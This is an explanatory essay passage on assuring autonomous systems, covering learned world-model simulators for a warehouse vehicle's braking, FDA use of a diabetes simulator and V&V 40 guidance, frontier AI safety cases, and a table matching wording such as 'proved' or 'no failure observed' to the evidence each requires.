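If a black-box neural simulator replaces the braking equation, the safety case loses its simplest premise, a number such as 4 m/s² that someone can measure. A benchmark score can't yet replace that measurement, as Zhang and colleagues explained in July 2026 for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. VBench, for example, measures how good a generated video looks and how well it matches the request. Newer tests such as VideoPhy check whether objects behave in physically plausible ways, but a model can score well despite weak physical reasoning, and leading models still make basic physical mistakes. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to keep requiring rigorous field tests until better methods exist.

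They also warn against using the same learned model to train a system and to test it. If the model understates the risk of skidding in rain, the vehicle learns to drive too fast and then passes its test. The same problem arises in the warehouse if the simulator uses a deceleration of 5 m/s² for damp floors when the true figure is 4. A planner trained in it learns that 15 m is enough to stop from 10 m/s, and it will pass a million simulated trials. On the real floor, it hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s. The 3,000 clean runs in the Bayesian calculation would be worthless if they came from this simulator.

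A separate simulator may be hard to get. The most useful one often belongs to the vendor, because it depends on private details of the product's sensors and known faults. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask for independence in both who carries out the evaluation and who sets the test conditions.

Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* turns their findings into questions for anyone deploying such a model. What must the model represent for this use, and which real-world evidence shows that it does? Where does it stop being reliable? Who approved the evidence, and who can halt the deployment? The vehicle's safety case answers most of these questions, but it doesn't name anyone with the authority to stop the vehicle.

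Researchers at the University of York are developing models intended from the start for use in safety cases. Zou, one of them, notes that a planner, a simulator, a monitor and a safety case may each define the system's limits differently. For example, the planner's designers may have counted damp floors as normal, while the safety case excludes them. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes a single description that both people and programs can read. It records the conditions under which a system can operate safely, what causes what, and how uncertain each part is. In the warehouse, it might link a burst pipe to a wet floor, the wet floor to weaker braking, and weaker braking to a lower speed limit. Engineers could then trace each safety requirement back to the hazard behind it. They would still need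 evidence for every link, and so far the York group has illustrated the method with examples from autonomous driving.

### A regulator that accepts simulations

In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agreed that a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes could replace animal trials of programs that control insulin doses. The simulator, from the universities of Virginia and Padua, is a world model in the strict sense because it predicts how blood sugar responds to food and insulin. Its 300 virtual patients use the same equations with different parameters. Developers still had to test their programs on people afterwards.

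The FDA's 2023 guidance on the credibility of such models draws on V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. A manufacturer first states its question and exactly how it will use the model to answer it. It then judges the risk of relying on the model, which depends on how much weight the model has in the decision and how much harm a wrong decision could do. The higher the risk, the more evidence the manufacturer needs. The braking formula might need little evidence if the engineers use it to choose which speeds to test, but a great deal if they use it in place of the tests.

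The guidance also separates agreement with the data used for fitting from agreement with new data, so a good fit doesn't count as validation. It covers models based on physics or other known mechanisms and leaves out stand-alone machine-learning models, so it would apply to a formula with a fitted b but not to a black-box simulator.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have also adopted safety cases. The top claim in these cases is often a yes-or-no statement such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable risk". Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) observe in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that developers often can't make such a statement without qualification. The researchers applied Bloomfield and Rushby's method to an argument that a model can't give much help with cyberattacks, and found it hard to put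 a number on their confidence.

An argument of that kind depends on tests of what the model can do. Proof can't establish the top claim, because nobody has a mathematical definition of unacceptable risk or a model of everyone who might use the system. Proof could support narrower claims beneath it, such as that the software around a model gives it no way to open a network connection, or that a logging program records every command. Machine-written proofs about compiled code make such claims realistic. The claims would still depend on the hardware and on staff setting the system up as the proof assumes, and testers would have to check both.

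### Wording that fits the evidence

Much confusion about safety comes from using one word, such as "verified", for several kinds of evidence. More exact wording is available for each.

| Wording | Evidence it requires | What to state with it |
|---|---|---|
| "Proved for all parameter values" | A proof that treats the parameters as symbols | The model's equations |
| "Proved for every deceleration of at least 4 m/s²" | A proof that covers a set of values | Why the real brake should stay within the set |
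| "Proved for this network" | A verifier's result for one set of weights | The version of the network, the range of inputs and the allowance for rounding |
| "Proved in the model, with a stated allowance for model error" | A proof and a bound on the error per step | The number of steps, and where and how the engineers measured the error |
| "The next run fails with probability at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁵" | A proof, 90% prior confidence in its premise and 3,000 clean runs | The grounds for the 90% |
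| "Fails in at most 1 run in 1,000, with 95% confidence" | 3,000 independent clean runs | How the testers chose the runs |
| "Slows down when a brake test contradicts the model" | A monitor and a fallback that work together | The time between tests, and the hazards they can't reveal |
| "No failure observed in 3,000 runs" | An honest record | The conditions of the runs |

The word "never" in the vehicle's top claim doesn't match any of these. The engineers could instead write: "At up to 10 m/s, the vehicle stops within 17.5 m if it reacts within half a second and its brake delivers at least 4 m/s². The brake delivered at least 4.6 m/s² in 40 hard stops on sealed indoor floors with loads of up to 500 kg. In 3,000 emergency stops under the same conditions, the vehicle hit nothing. We have not tested it with glass doors."
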